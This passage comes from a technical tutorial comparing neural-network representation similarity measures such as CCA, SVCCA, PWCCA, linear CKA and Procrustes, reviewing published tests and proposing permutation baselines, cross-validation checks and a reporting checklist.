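| RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

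In the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always finds the matching layer, while the CCA scores are close to guessing or worse. Changing SVCCA's 99% cut-off does not help. In the Transformers, every score does far better than guessing, and mean CCA beats linear CKA at both points.

Picking the same layer every time would be right in exactly one case out of nine, or 11.1%. Mean CCA is right in only 1.4% of cases, so it must systematically score wrong layers above the right one.

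In the convolutional networks, linear CKA found 99.3% of the matches. Linear HSIC, which is the same score without dividing by the overall size of both layers' activations, found only 22.2%. Without that division, a layer with large activations can get a high score against almost any other layer.

The test checks only the order of the scores, so a method could pass with 0.31 for the right layer and 0.30 for all the others. We can't use it to judge whether a score of 0.8 is high. It also assumes that layers in the same position do the same job in every training run, which is plausible but not guaranteed for networks of identical design.

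Some independent evidence supports linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and CKA indicated that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

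### Why convolutional networks and Transformers might differ

Kornblith and colleagues note that the Transformer layers all have the same width, but they don't explain the gap between the two kinds of network. The explanation that follows is conjecture.

Width is the obvious suspect, because it affects the null baseline. If we flatten the convolutional layers, the first layer has 16,384 columns and the seventh has 2,304. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, unrelated layers of these sizes would score as follows:

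| Layers compared | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh with seventh | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Seventh with first | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| First with first | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Under mean CCA, both layers have a higher baseline with the wrong partner than with the right one. The seventh layer's baseline is higher with the first layer because the first layer is wider. The first layer's baseline is higher with a narrow partner because the correlations are then less spread out, which raises their plain average. Squaring the correlations removes the bias toward the wrong partner for the first layer but not for the seventh. This would fit the observation that mean squared CCA is near chance and mean CCA is far below it.

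In the Transformers, every pair of layers has the same very low baseline, so it can't favor a wrong layer.

The baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because truncation reduces the number of directions and so should have helped, yet SVCCA did hardly better than CCA at any cut-off. Another possible explanation is that corresponding convolutional layers share mainly their high-variance directions, while Transformer sublayers also share many low-variance ones. The regression results give this some support. Linear regression gives more weight to high-variance directions in the layer it predicts, and it did much better than CCA in the convolutional networks but much worse in the Transformers.

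Repeating the convolutional test with activations averaged over positions would help distinguish between the two explanations. The widest layer would then have only 64 columns, so the baseline would fall nearly to zero. If mean CCA still failed, we would have to look for the cause in the networks.

### Different runs against different layers

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) set a harder test in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argue that a good score should change when, and only when, a change to the network affects what it can do. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should score as more similar to each other than to distant layers of the same network.

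They used pairs of BERT models, which are Transformers trained to fill in missing words, and averaged over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. Under linear CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. They also tested orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other. This distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five positions apart.

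PWCCA's failure here is consistent with its 96.1% in the matching test. In that test, all the candidates came from a different network, so anything peculiar to one training run lowered every candidate's score. Here, the competing layers come from the same network and share its peculiarities. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mostly affects unimportant directions, that these directions carry over between layers of the same network, and that CCA gives them too much weight.

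In their second test, the researchers took the opposite approach. They deleted the principal components of a BERT model's last layer one after another, starting with the smallest. To see what was lost, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the altered layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between two training runs.

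| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had lost more than half of that advantage before the change in linear CKA could be distinguished from the difference between two runs.

This follows from how linear CKA weights directions. Comparing a layer with a truncated copy of itself gives

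$$\text{linear CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

where $k$ directions remain and $\lambda_i$ is the squared singular value of direction $i$. For the layer of 500 directions with singular values $1/i$, deleting 97% of the directions leaves CKA above 0.9999.

PWCCA's good result depends on the program counting the missing directions as correlations of zero. The truncated copy lies entirely within the span of the original, so every correlation CCA returns is 1, and the original PWCCA formula gives 1 no matter how many directions we delete.

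Ding and colleagues may also have centered their data along the wrong axis. They put neurons in rows and examples in columns, but write that they subtract the mean from each column instead of each row. This may only be a slip in the wording, but if the code did the same, the remaining neuron means could have inflated linear CKA in particular.

### Whether scores follow behavior

Both tests rest on intuition about which layers ought to be similar. To replace it with something measurable, Ding and colleagues used the following procedure:

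1. Collect layers that differ in some respect, such as training run or depth.
2. Measure a behavior for each one, such as the accuracy of a probe.
3. Take the layer with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. For every other layer, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if greater distance always goes with a greater difference in accuracy.

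These are the results for language models:

| What varies | Behavior | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining run and depth | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining run and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
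| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Linear CKA performs slightly better than the other scores when depth varies, and PWCCA does when small components disappear, as in the earlier tests. Procrustes is close to the best score in every row except the last, where all three are nearly useless. The results were no better for image networks tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures, with average correlations of 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.057 for linear CKA. PWCCA has no result for these networks because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

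The fourth row suggests that a score should not always ignore differences between random starts. It covers 100 BERT models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and did about equally well on ordinary test data. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs built to mislead a model that relies on shared words. The distances between their layers, though computed on ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences in accuracy. Some of the variation between runs that looked like noise in the first test was therefore linked to behavior.

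In the last layer of these models, the rank correlation was 0.574 for PWCCA, 0.609 for plain mean CCA, and only 0.192 for linear CKA. Projection weighting therefore gave no advantage there, but it did help in the test with deleted components, where PWCCA averaged 0.87 over the five layers tested and mean CCA averaged about 0.75.

### A wider benchmark

Klabunde and colleagues' ReSi benchmark evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests. Two compare similarity with differences in the models' accuracy and outputs. Three use groups of models deliberately trained in different ways, and check whether models score as more similar within a group than across groups. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers of one network get further apart.

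The table shows one example each from the graph, language and image domains, in that order: a graph network that classifies photos by how they are linked, BERT on film reviews, and ResNet-18. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other rows measure how well a score separates the groups, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
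| Difference in accuracy | −0.05 / −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.01 / −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.38 / −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 |
| Trained on true or random labels | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 |
| Trained with or without a shortcut | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.36 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 |
| Trained on altered inputs | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 |
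| Distance between layers | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 |

Across all models and datasets, linear CKA ranked first among the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Measures based on CCA did worse overall than those that align two layers or compare similarities between examples.

The last row shows the same split between kinds of network. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly in the graph network and in BERT, whose layers all have the same width, and almost fails in the convolutional ResNet-18. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one small network, but this doesn't identify the cause.

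PWCCA's low scores for BERT are much less informative than they look, because there were too few examples for the number of neurons. The film-review validation set has 872 sentences and the layer has 768 neurons. Two subspaces that large have to overlap in a space of 871 dimensions, so more than 660 of the 768 canonical correlations are 1 whatever the models have learned. This left PWCCA very little information for telling models apart. SVCCA, which truncates first, did better in all five tests that compare different models. Sample size can't explain PWCCA's results for the graph network, where 10,000 examples and 256 neurons give a baseline of only 0.026 for the mean squared correlation.

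ReSi also includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether each layer is first scaled to the same overall size, so comparing them tests preprocessing directly. In the graph network, scaling raised the rank correlation with differences in outputs from −0.18 to 0.63. In BERT, it lowered the separation between models trained on true and random labels from 0.86 to 0.49. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the overall size of the activations may carry meaning in such cases. They did not vary the preprocessing of the CCA measures, so the benchmark doesn't show how much different preprocessing would have changed those measures' ranks.

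### Comparing layers with labels

CCA does well in speech models, although for a different task. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) compared each layer of six models with properties of the speech: which of 39 phones (basic speech sounds) a segment contains, which of 500 words it is, and what the word means. She tried ten versions of CCA, including plain averages over different parts of the list of correlations, SVCCA with cut-offs from 50% to 99% of the variance, and PWCCA.

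Nine of the ten gave similar curves across the layers. The tenth kept only the highest correlation, which was close to its maximum in every layer for phones and words. The curves also hardly changed when she fitted the linear combinations on some of the data and computed the correlations on the rest.

This agreement is encouraging, but the setting favors it. The layers within each model have the same width, and the labels are the same for every layer, so a change of pipeline tends to move the whole curve up or down. In a comparison of layers from different networks, both sets of layers can vary in width and in how their variance is spread.

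Pasad then trained small predictors on single layers for four tasks: recognizing phones, transcribing speech, and two kinds of classification by what the speaker wants. PWCCA and the accuracy of a linear classifier tracked task performance better than linear CKA. She recommends PWCCA, partly because its values were also comparable across models. PWCCA did less well for phone content, mainly because of the data2vec family of models. Predictors trained on two layers of another model failed completely at transcription, even though those layers had a CCA score of about 0.6. Pasad takes this as a reminder that performance also depends on how well the predictor trains.

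Linear CKA never rose above 0.4 for phones and words or above 0.2 for meaning, so it was hard to tell what counted as a high score. We should expect a low maximum when we compare a layer with labels. If 39 phones are equally common, the labels vary equally in 38 directions. Suppose a layer with singular values $1/i$ encodes them perfectly in its first 38 directions. Then mean CCA is 1, but linear CKA is only 0.25, because most of the layer's variance is in one direction while the labels' variance is spread evenly over 38.

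Procrustes distance was steady in the tests on BERT but failed here. For word meaning, it gave similarities near zero in every layer, and sometimes below zero, which should be impossible.

### How linear CKA can mislead

In the deletion test, linear CKA stayed high while a layer lost information. Linear CKA can also fall sharply when very little of importance has changed.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a centered layer, copy it, and shift some of the examples in the copy by the same amount in the same direction. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that stay in place, $S$ the set of those examples and $x$ an example's activations. As the shift grows, linear CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

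$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is the layer's effective number of dimensions, which equals the actual number if all directions have the same variance. The reason is that the shift eventually dominates the copy's variance. CKA then measures only how much of the original layer's variance separates the shifted examples from the rest.

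Suppose a layer has ten directions of equal variance, and one of them separates two equally common classes. If we move one class further from the other, the classes are as easy to tell apart as before, but CKA between the original and shifted layers falls toward $1\times0.1\times\sqrt{10}=0.32$. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it.

A single example can have the same effect. With 10,000 examples and the same ten directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, we calculate that moving one example in the copy by 316 standard deviations along one direction lowers linear CKA from 1 to 0.28. Mean CCA drops only to 0.93, because the other nine directions still match exactly. SVCCA would have the same problem as CKA if the example moved by about 3,000 standard deviations, because a 99% variance cut-off would then keep only the direction that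 the outlier created.

A few examples can also dominate real layers. Davari and colleagues cite 2022 work by Nguyen and colleagues on very wide and deep networks, in which a small number of dominant images made long runs of later layers appear almost identical under CKA. Davari and colleagues also report that they could raise or lower CKA by optimization without substantially changing what the networks did.

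Two sets of data can also score high without containing the same information. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them until they scored close to 1 against recordings from monkeys' brains. They then checked whether a decoder could read the experimental conditions from the adjusted numbers as well as from the recordings. For one dataset, the decoder did worse on the adjusted numbers even when linear CKA was close to 1. The missing information was in lower-variance directions, which contributed little to the CKA score.

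Within a single dataset, the score needed before most of the information was present ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The score also varied between datasets for the same measure. With a version of Procrustes distance rescaled so that 1 means identical, about 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another. A fixed threshold for "similar" therefore makes little sense for these measures. Cloos and colleagues did not test CCA, but its scores depend on layer width and the number of examples, so we have no reason to expect a fixed threshold there either.

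Procrustes captured the smaller directions earlier in the optimization. When two layers' directions are aligned, Procrustes weights each match by the product of the singular values, while linear CKA uses the product of their squares. For the two layers with singular values $1/i$ that match only in their first direction, Procrustes similarity is 0.61, compared with 0.92 for linear CKA and 0.002 for mean squared CCA.

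### Which early findings survive

The first papers on SVCCA and PWCCA drew conclusions about how networks learn, and a different score supports some of those conclusions better than others.

The claim that lower layers settle first rests on SVCCA and PWCCA, and mean CCA did not clearly support it in a recurrent network. None of the tests above repeats the experiment with CKA or Procrustes. Any score that ignores invertible linear transformations can also make the first layer look settled before it is trained. A first convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters takes 27 numbers as input at each position of a color image. Before the ReLU, every filter's output is a linear combination of those 27 numbers plus a constant. Any 27 linearly independent filters therefore span the same subspace, and if we treat positions as examples, mean CCA between the untrained and the trained layer is 1 even if training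 has changed every filter. The ReLU weakens this effect, but we would still expect the first layer to score as close to its final state from the start, so some of the early settling may come from the score. Freezing the lower layers early and measuring the network's accuracy would test the practical claim without using a similarity score.

The finding that networks trained on true labels are more similar to each other than networks that memorize random ones is better supported, because Morcos and colleagues saw it with PWCCA, SVCCA and the plain mean. In ReSi, both linear CKA and SVCCA perfectly separated image networks by how random their training labels had been. This result is related but doesn't replicate the finding, because the benchmark rewards scores that rate memorizing networks as more similar to each other than to networks from other groups. If memorizing networks really have little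 in common, a score that shows this correctly could do worse on the benchmark, which may partly explain PWCCA's 0.81 for images. Most scores separated language and graph networks much less clearly, so the finding is best supported for image classification, where it was first reported.

Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this with linear CKA and found that similarity levels off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. The null baseline of both scores rises with width, so chance could explain some of the increase.

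The idea that intermediate layers differ greatly between training runs has fared worst. Kornblith and colleagues attribute it to the SVCCA paper and to Wang and colleagues' work on matching groups of neurons, and they dispute it by citing CKA's 99.3% accuracy in matching corresponding layers. That figure shows that corresponding layers are closer to each other than to other layers, which is hard to explain if they have nothing in common, but it doesn't show that they are close. As described in the section on truncation, the networks are similar mainly in the high-variance directions that dominate CKA and differ in many of the low-variance directions that CCA counts equally. Whether we call the layers similar depends on how much those low-variance directions matter, and the tests on BERT suggest that some of them do.

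Comparisons between different designs also depended on the score. Under SVCCA, a plain convolutional network and a residual network had seemed to diverge in their higher layers. Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar SVCCA pattern in their own pair of networks, but linear CKA showed a clear correspondence between the layers of the two designs, so the growing difference in the higher layers came at least partly from the score. Linear CKA did show a difference in later layers between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, although their early layers were similar.

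## Checking whether a similarity depends on the pipeline

A researcher can test most steps of the pipeline without training another network by running the same code on altered copies of the activations. The order of the checks matters because an error found in an early check makes the later results meaningless.

### Comparing a layer with a remix of itself

The first check compares a layer's activation matrix $X$ with $XA$, where $A$ is a random invertible matrix. The correct CCA score is 1, so a lower score points to a fault in the code, such as too large a regularization constant or a divisor that counts silent neurons. Rounding errors can also lower the score if $A$ shrinks some directions almost to zero, so a rotation followed by a mild rescaling of the neurons is safer than a matrix of random numbers.

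Several faults pass this check:

- Too few examples. If a layer has as many neurons as examples, CCA gives 1 for any pair of layers. A transposed matrix passes for the same reason, since the code then sees thousands of neurons and a few hundred examples.
- Wrong weights. Every correlation is 1, so every weighted average is 1, whatever the PWCCA weights are.
- Examples in a different order. Both matrices come from one network, so their rows always match.
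- Missing centering. $X$ and $XA$ have the same span whether or not we center them.

Adding a constant to one neuron of the copy tests whether the code centers activations. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, and we add 10 to one of them. Code that doesn't center gives a mean CCA of 0.55 for a layer of two neurons, but 0.998 for a layer of 500. The test therefore needs a narrow layer, where the score falls well below the 1 that centering would give.

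SVCCA should give 1 after a rotation, but a general remix can lower its score even if the code is correct, because truncation may then keep different directions. The size of the drop depends on the cut-off rule. Suppose we remix the layer with singular values $1, 1/2, \dots, 1/500$ so that every direction has the same variance. Of the 500 directions, a 99% variance cut-off keeps 54 in the original and 495 in the copy, so at least 49 of the 54 correlations must be 1. If we instead keep 20 directions of each, the two sets may barely overlap.

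### Shuffling the examples

The next step is to measure the null baseline by shuffling the rows of the other layer, $Y$, while keeping $X$ unchanged. Shuffling real activations is better than generating random numbers because it preserves silent neurons and uneven variances. If 100 of 500 neurons in each layer were silent, the baseline for mean CCA on 10,000 examples would be 0.17, compared with 0.19 for random numbers in all 500 neurons.

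Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to correct the real one. Their method works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing, $s_{\text{obs}}$, and choose a significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Sort all $K+1$ scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is number $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ on the list. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, it is the 191st of 201.
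4. Compute the p-value,
$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores}\ge s_{\text{obs}}}{K+1}.$$
5. Compute the corrected score,
$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the layers are unrelated, the real pairing is like any random pairing, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The chance that it ranks in the top ten is just under 5%, so unrelated layers get a corrected score above zero at most 5% of the time. The correction leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged.

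For CCA, each shuffle takes less computation than a full rerun. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ only reorders the rows of its orthonormal basis $Q_Y$ in the same way, so we only have to recompute $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$ and its singular values.

A simpler version replaces the threshold with the average of the shuffled scores, $b$, and computes $(s-b)/(1-b)$. Gröger and colleagues found that this also removed the inflation from unrelated data. The two versions differ when the shuffled scores vary a lot. For two single neurons on 20 examples, the absolute correlation averages 0.19 by chance, but the 95% threshold is 0.44. An observed correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.51 with the average and 0.28 with the threshold.

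Researchers often compare every pair of layers in two networks and report the highest score. The search must then be repeated for each shuffle, because the highest score is inflated even if each pair is corrected separately. Two unrelated networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and about 14 of them would exceed a 5% threshold by chance. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, find the highest score again, and build the list of shuffled scores from these maxima.

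### When shuffling gives the wrong baseline

Shuffling rows individually is valid only if they are interchangeable, and positions in the same image or tokens in the same sentence are not. It destroys the dependence between them and makes the baseline too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. For a convolutional layer with positions as examples, that means shuffling whole images and leaving the positions within each image in order. Border positions are then still paired with border positions, so the baseline includes any similarity that comes only from padding. Sentences differ in length, so a researcher could swap only sentences of equal length, or use the same number of tokens from each.

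Regressing out unwanted variables before CCA causes a related problem. It makes the remaining values depend on one another, so ordinary shuffling is no longer valid, according to *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020). Centering each class separately has the same effect, but shuffling only within classes avoids the problem.

The same paper warns against using simple shuffles to count how many canonical correlations are real, because this test gives too many false positives for every correlation after the first. If only the first correlation is real, the second is the highest of the chance correlations, but it is compared with the second-highest chance correlation from each shuffle. The paper instead tests the correlations in order, removing what the earlier ones explain.

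Shuffling the examples cannot recover the information that CCA loses when the layers have at least $n-1$ independent neurons, where $n$ is the number of examples. Every pairing of the examples then gives the same score, so the p-value is 1. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated layers, mean CCA peaked when the width was about equal to $n$ and then fell in proportion to $n$ divided by the width. We would expect this fall if their program divides the sum of about $n$ perfect correlations by the number of neurons, so a low score in this range is no more informative than a perfect one.

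A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that the layers are related, and the relationship may come entirely from the inputs. For example, two random linear maps of the same images span the same subspace if each has at least as many outputs as inputs. Their mean CCA is 1 both before and after the correction, although neither map was trained. Comparing untrained networks of the same design gives a second baseline that includes this effect.

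### The digit networks after the correction

The simple version of the correction is easy to apply to the two networks trained on handwritten digits. The baselines come from one set of random numbers rather than repeated shuffles, but with 10,000 examples the baseline scores vary very little.

| Score | Original | Baseline | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.407 | 0.191 | 0.27 |
| PWCCA | 0.715 | 0.192 | 0.65 |
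| SVCCA, 20 directions | 0.733 | 0.035 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the top 20 | 0.958 | 0.411 | 0.93 |

For mean CCA, the calculation is $(0.407-0.191)/(1-0.191)=0.27$. After the correction, zero means "no better than chance" for all four scores, but the gap between the lowest and highest grows from 0.55 to 0.66. The scores disagree mainly because they weight directions differently, so a researcher still has to decide which directions matter.

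### What the correction did to claims of convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Larger networks tend to have wider layers and more of them, so chance alone could produce such a rise in measured similarity.

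Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the best match over all layers. The layer widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of examples. For each score, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability, before and after the correction.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
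| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Unbiased CKA already corrects for having few examples, so the trend it showed beforehand probably came mostly from searching more layers in deeper models. Gröger and colleagues saw the same loss of trend for SVCCA on a smaller set of 48 pairs, but give no correlation for it. The nearest-neighbor score hardly changed. They conclude that larger models increasingly agree on which examples are close to each other, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

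All 204 pairs remained significantly similar after the correction, so the models do have something in common. The evidence is weaker only for the claim that this similarity grows with ability, and even there a trend of 0.45 remains. The RV coefficient, an older statistic that equals linear CKA on centered data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on the smaller set, so how much of the trend survives depends partly on which models are compared.

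### Repeating the comparison on half of the data

The third check is to split the examples at random into two halves, compute the similarity of the two layers on each half, and see whether the scores agree. Running CCA between one half and the other, even for the same network, would only give a null baseline, because their rows refer to different examples.

A large difference between the halves means the score depends on a few unusual examples or there is too little data. Agreement is less informative, because both halves have the same bias. Suppose again that two layers of 500 neurons share 100 directions exactly and are otherwise unrelated, so the correct mean squared correlation is 0.2. If we split 1,000 examples, each half has only 500 examples for 500 neurons, and both scores are 1.

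The difference between the scores on the halves and on the full set is more useful, because it lets us estimate the score for unlimited data. For these layers, the expected score is 0.232 on all 10,000 examples and 0.265 on each half. Halving the number of examples roughly doubles the part of the score that is due to chance, so the estimate is $2\times0.232-0.265=0.20$. This works for the mean squared correlation if there are many times more examples than neurons.

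We can also use the halves to test truncation within one network. Each principal direction is a set of weights on the layer's neurons, which are the same in both halves, so we can compare directions between halves. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ hold the weights of the directions kept in each half, the singular values of $V_1^{\mathsf T}V_2$ are the cosines of the angles between the two kept subspaces. If some are far below 1, the choice of examples affects which directions are kept, often because several directions near the cut-off have almost the same variance.

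### Fitting on some examples and scoring on others

CCA chooses its weights and measures the resulting correlations on the same examples. We can separate the two:

1. Split the examples into a fitting set and a test set. Keep all positions of an image, or all tokens of a text, in the same set.
2. Center, truncate and run CCA on the fitting set only, and save the weights for each canonical pair.
3. Apply these weights to the test set and compute the correlation of each pair there.
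4. Average the test correlations, including any negative ones.

For unrelated layers, the result averages zero no matter how few examples we use for fitting, because the chance patterns in the fitting set don't recur outside it. The table compares this with the other corrections for the layers that share 100 of 500 directions, where the correct value is 0.20.

| Mean squared correlation | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
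|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Corrected for the baseline | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Estimated from halves | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fitted on these, tested on others | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The baseline correction gives too low a value on 1,000 examples because it overestimates how well the unshared directions match the other layer by chance. It assumes they match as well as they would if nothing were shared, but 400 unshared directions have fewer directions to match by chance than 500 would. Corrected scores from different numbers of examples are therefore still not fully comparable.

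Measuring correlation on new examples gives the right answer here because the shared directions match perfectly, but it underestimates weaker matches. Suppose a neuron has a true correlation of 0.5 with the best combination of 500 uncorrelated neurons in another layer. If we fit the combination on 1,000 examples, the correlation is about 0.79 on those examples and 0.25 on new ones. With 10,000 examples, the two values are 0.54 and 0.46. The true correlation lies between the two values, so reporting both shows how much uncertainty remains.

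This check does not show whether the similarity comes from the inputs, class averages or padding, because all three also appear in the test set. It also does not help us choose a cut-off or an average.

### Changing the cut-off

If the pipeline includes truncation, the next step is to repeat it with different numbers of directions, for example 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, and compute the baseline each time. Suppose two layers share only their first 50 principal directions. With plenty of data, SVCCA is 1 up to 50 directions, 0.5 at 100 and 0.25 at 200. Multiplying each score by the number of directions makes the pattern clearer, because the product rises to 50 and stays there.

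Varying only the percentage of variance kept can make a score look more stable than it is. In the earlier example, where one neuron holds 99.02% of the layer's variance, cut-offs of 90%, 95% and 99% all keep one direction and so give the same score. A sweep over the number of directions still adds them in order of variance, so scaling the neurons differently could change the curve. If researchers select the cut-off that gives the highest score, they need to repeat that selection in every shuffle, as with the search over layers.

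### Using other measures on the same layers

The last check compares the CCA score with a neuron-level measure and with linear CKA. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders several measures by how flexible a mapping they allow between two representations. Soft matching allows only a pairing of neurons, Procrustes allows a rotation, and linear prediction allows any linear map. If scores are high only for the measures that allow more flexible mappings, the layers are similar roughly up to a rotation or a linear map, but their individual neurons don't match well.

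In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to each measure's own shuffled baseline.

| Neuron matching | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Individual neurons have counterparts |
| Low | High | High | Same subspace and similar variances, but different neurons |
| Low | Low | High | Same subspace, but different variances |
| Low | High | Low | Only the leading directions match |
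| High | High | Low | Many neurons repeat a few shared signals |

Agreement between measures is weak evidence if the measures are nearly the same. For example, linear CKA and the RV coefficient are equal on centered data, so reporting both adds nothing. All the measures also use the same recorded activations, so none of them would show if the examples were unrepresentative.

### A published test of preprocessing

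*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) varied the preprocessing in a test on artificial layers whose singular values fell off as $100/i$. The test deleted the 30 leading principal components and compared what remained with the original. It repeated this comparison for four versions of the activations: raw, centered, centered with each example scaled to unit length, and whitened.

Debiased CKA is corrected for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. Raju's proposed score, Shesha, measures whether two random halves of one layer's neurons give similar distances between examples.

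| Preprocessing | Debiased CKA with the original | Shesha of the remaining layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.076 | 0.276 |
| Centered | −0.076 | 0.417 |
| Centered, unit length | −0.083 | 0.417 |
| Whitened | −0.054 | 0.316 |

Under all four treatments, debiased CKA shows no similarity to the original, while Shesha still shows some consistency within the layer. Raju's contrast between the two scores therefore doesn't depend on the preprocessing.

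The test provides much less evidence about how sensitive CKA is to preprocessing in general. The formula for debiased CKA already centers the data, so the first two values should be nearly identical for any layer. The deleted components held at least 98% of the raw layer's variance, so deleting them left CKA close to zero, where it could not fall much further. Deleting one component had already lowered ordinary linear CKA to 0.27, so comparing the treatments at that point would have been more informative.

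Raju did not include a CCA score, but we can work out two for the centered layer. Mean CCA over the remaining directions would be 1, because they all lie within the original layer's span. SVCCA with 20 directions would be 0, because it would compare the original's first 20 components with its 31st to 50th. Whitening could change the SVCCA score but not the mean CCA. To learn how preprocessing affects a real comparison, a researcher would have to run the same treatments on two trained layers and report each score with its baseline.

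### What to report

A measure's name is not enough to reproduce a score. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) collected code from published studies and found that measures with the same name could give different scores for the same data. In its comparison of naming schemes, all of these differences came from variants of CKA.

The CCA family has the same problem, as the different cut-offs called 99% showed. Kang and colleagues say they use "CCA" to mean a truncated version. To compute PWCCA weights, Gröger and colleagues add up each canonical direction's absolute values over the examples, which they say follows the original code. The formula that Morcos and colleagues published instead adds up the direction's projections onto the neurons. If every direction has length 1, the weight Gröger and colleagues use depends on how evenly the direction's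 activity is spread over the examples and contains no information about variance.

A reader needs eight pieces of information to reproduce a score. The right-hand column gives them for the SVCCA score of the digit networks.

| Item | What to state | Digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Which ones, how many, and whether rows are images, positions, texts or tokens | 10,000 test images, one per row |
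| Matrix shape | Rows and columns for each layer when CCA or truncation begins | 10,000 by 500 for both |
| Centering | The axis, and whether it comes before truncation | Each neuron's mean over the images, before truncation |
| Scaling | Any rescaling of neurons, examples or the whole layer | None |
| Cut-off rule | A fixed number, a share of variance or a share of summed singular values | A fixed number |
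| Dimensions kept | The number for each layer | 20 and 20 |
| Summary statistic | The formula, including the divisor and any weights or threshold | Sum of the 20 correlations divided by 20 |
| Baseline | How it was obtained, and its value | One pair of random matrices of the same shape, cut to 20 directions: 0.035 |
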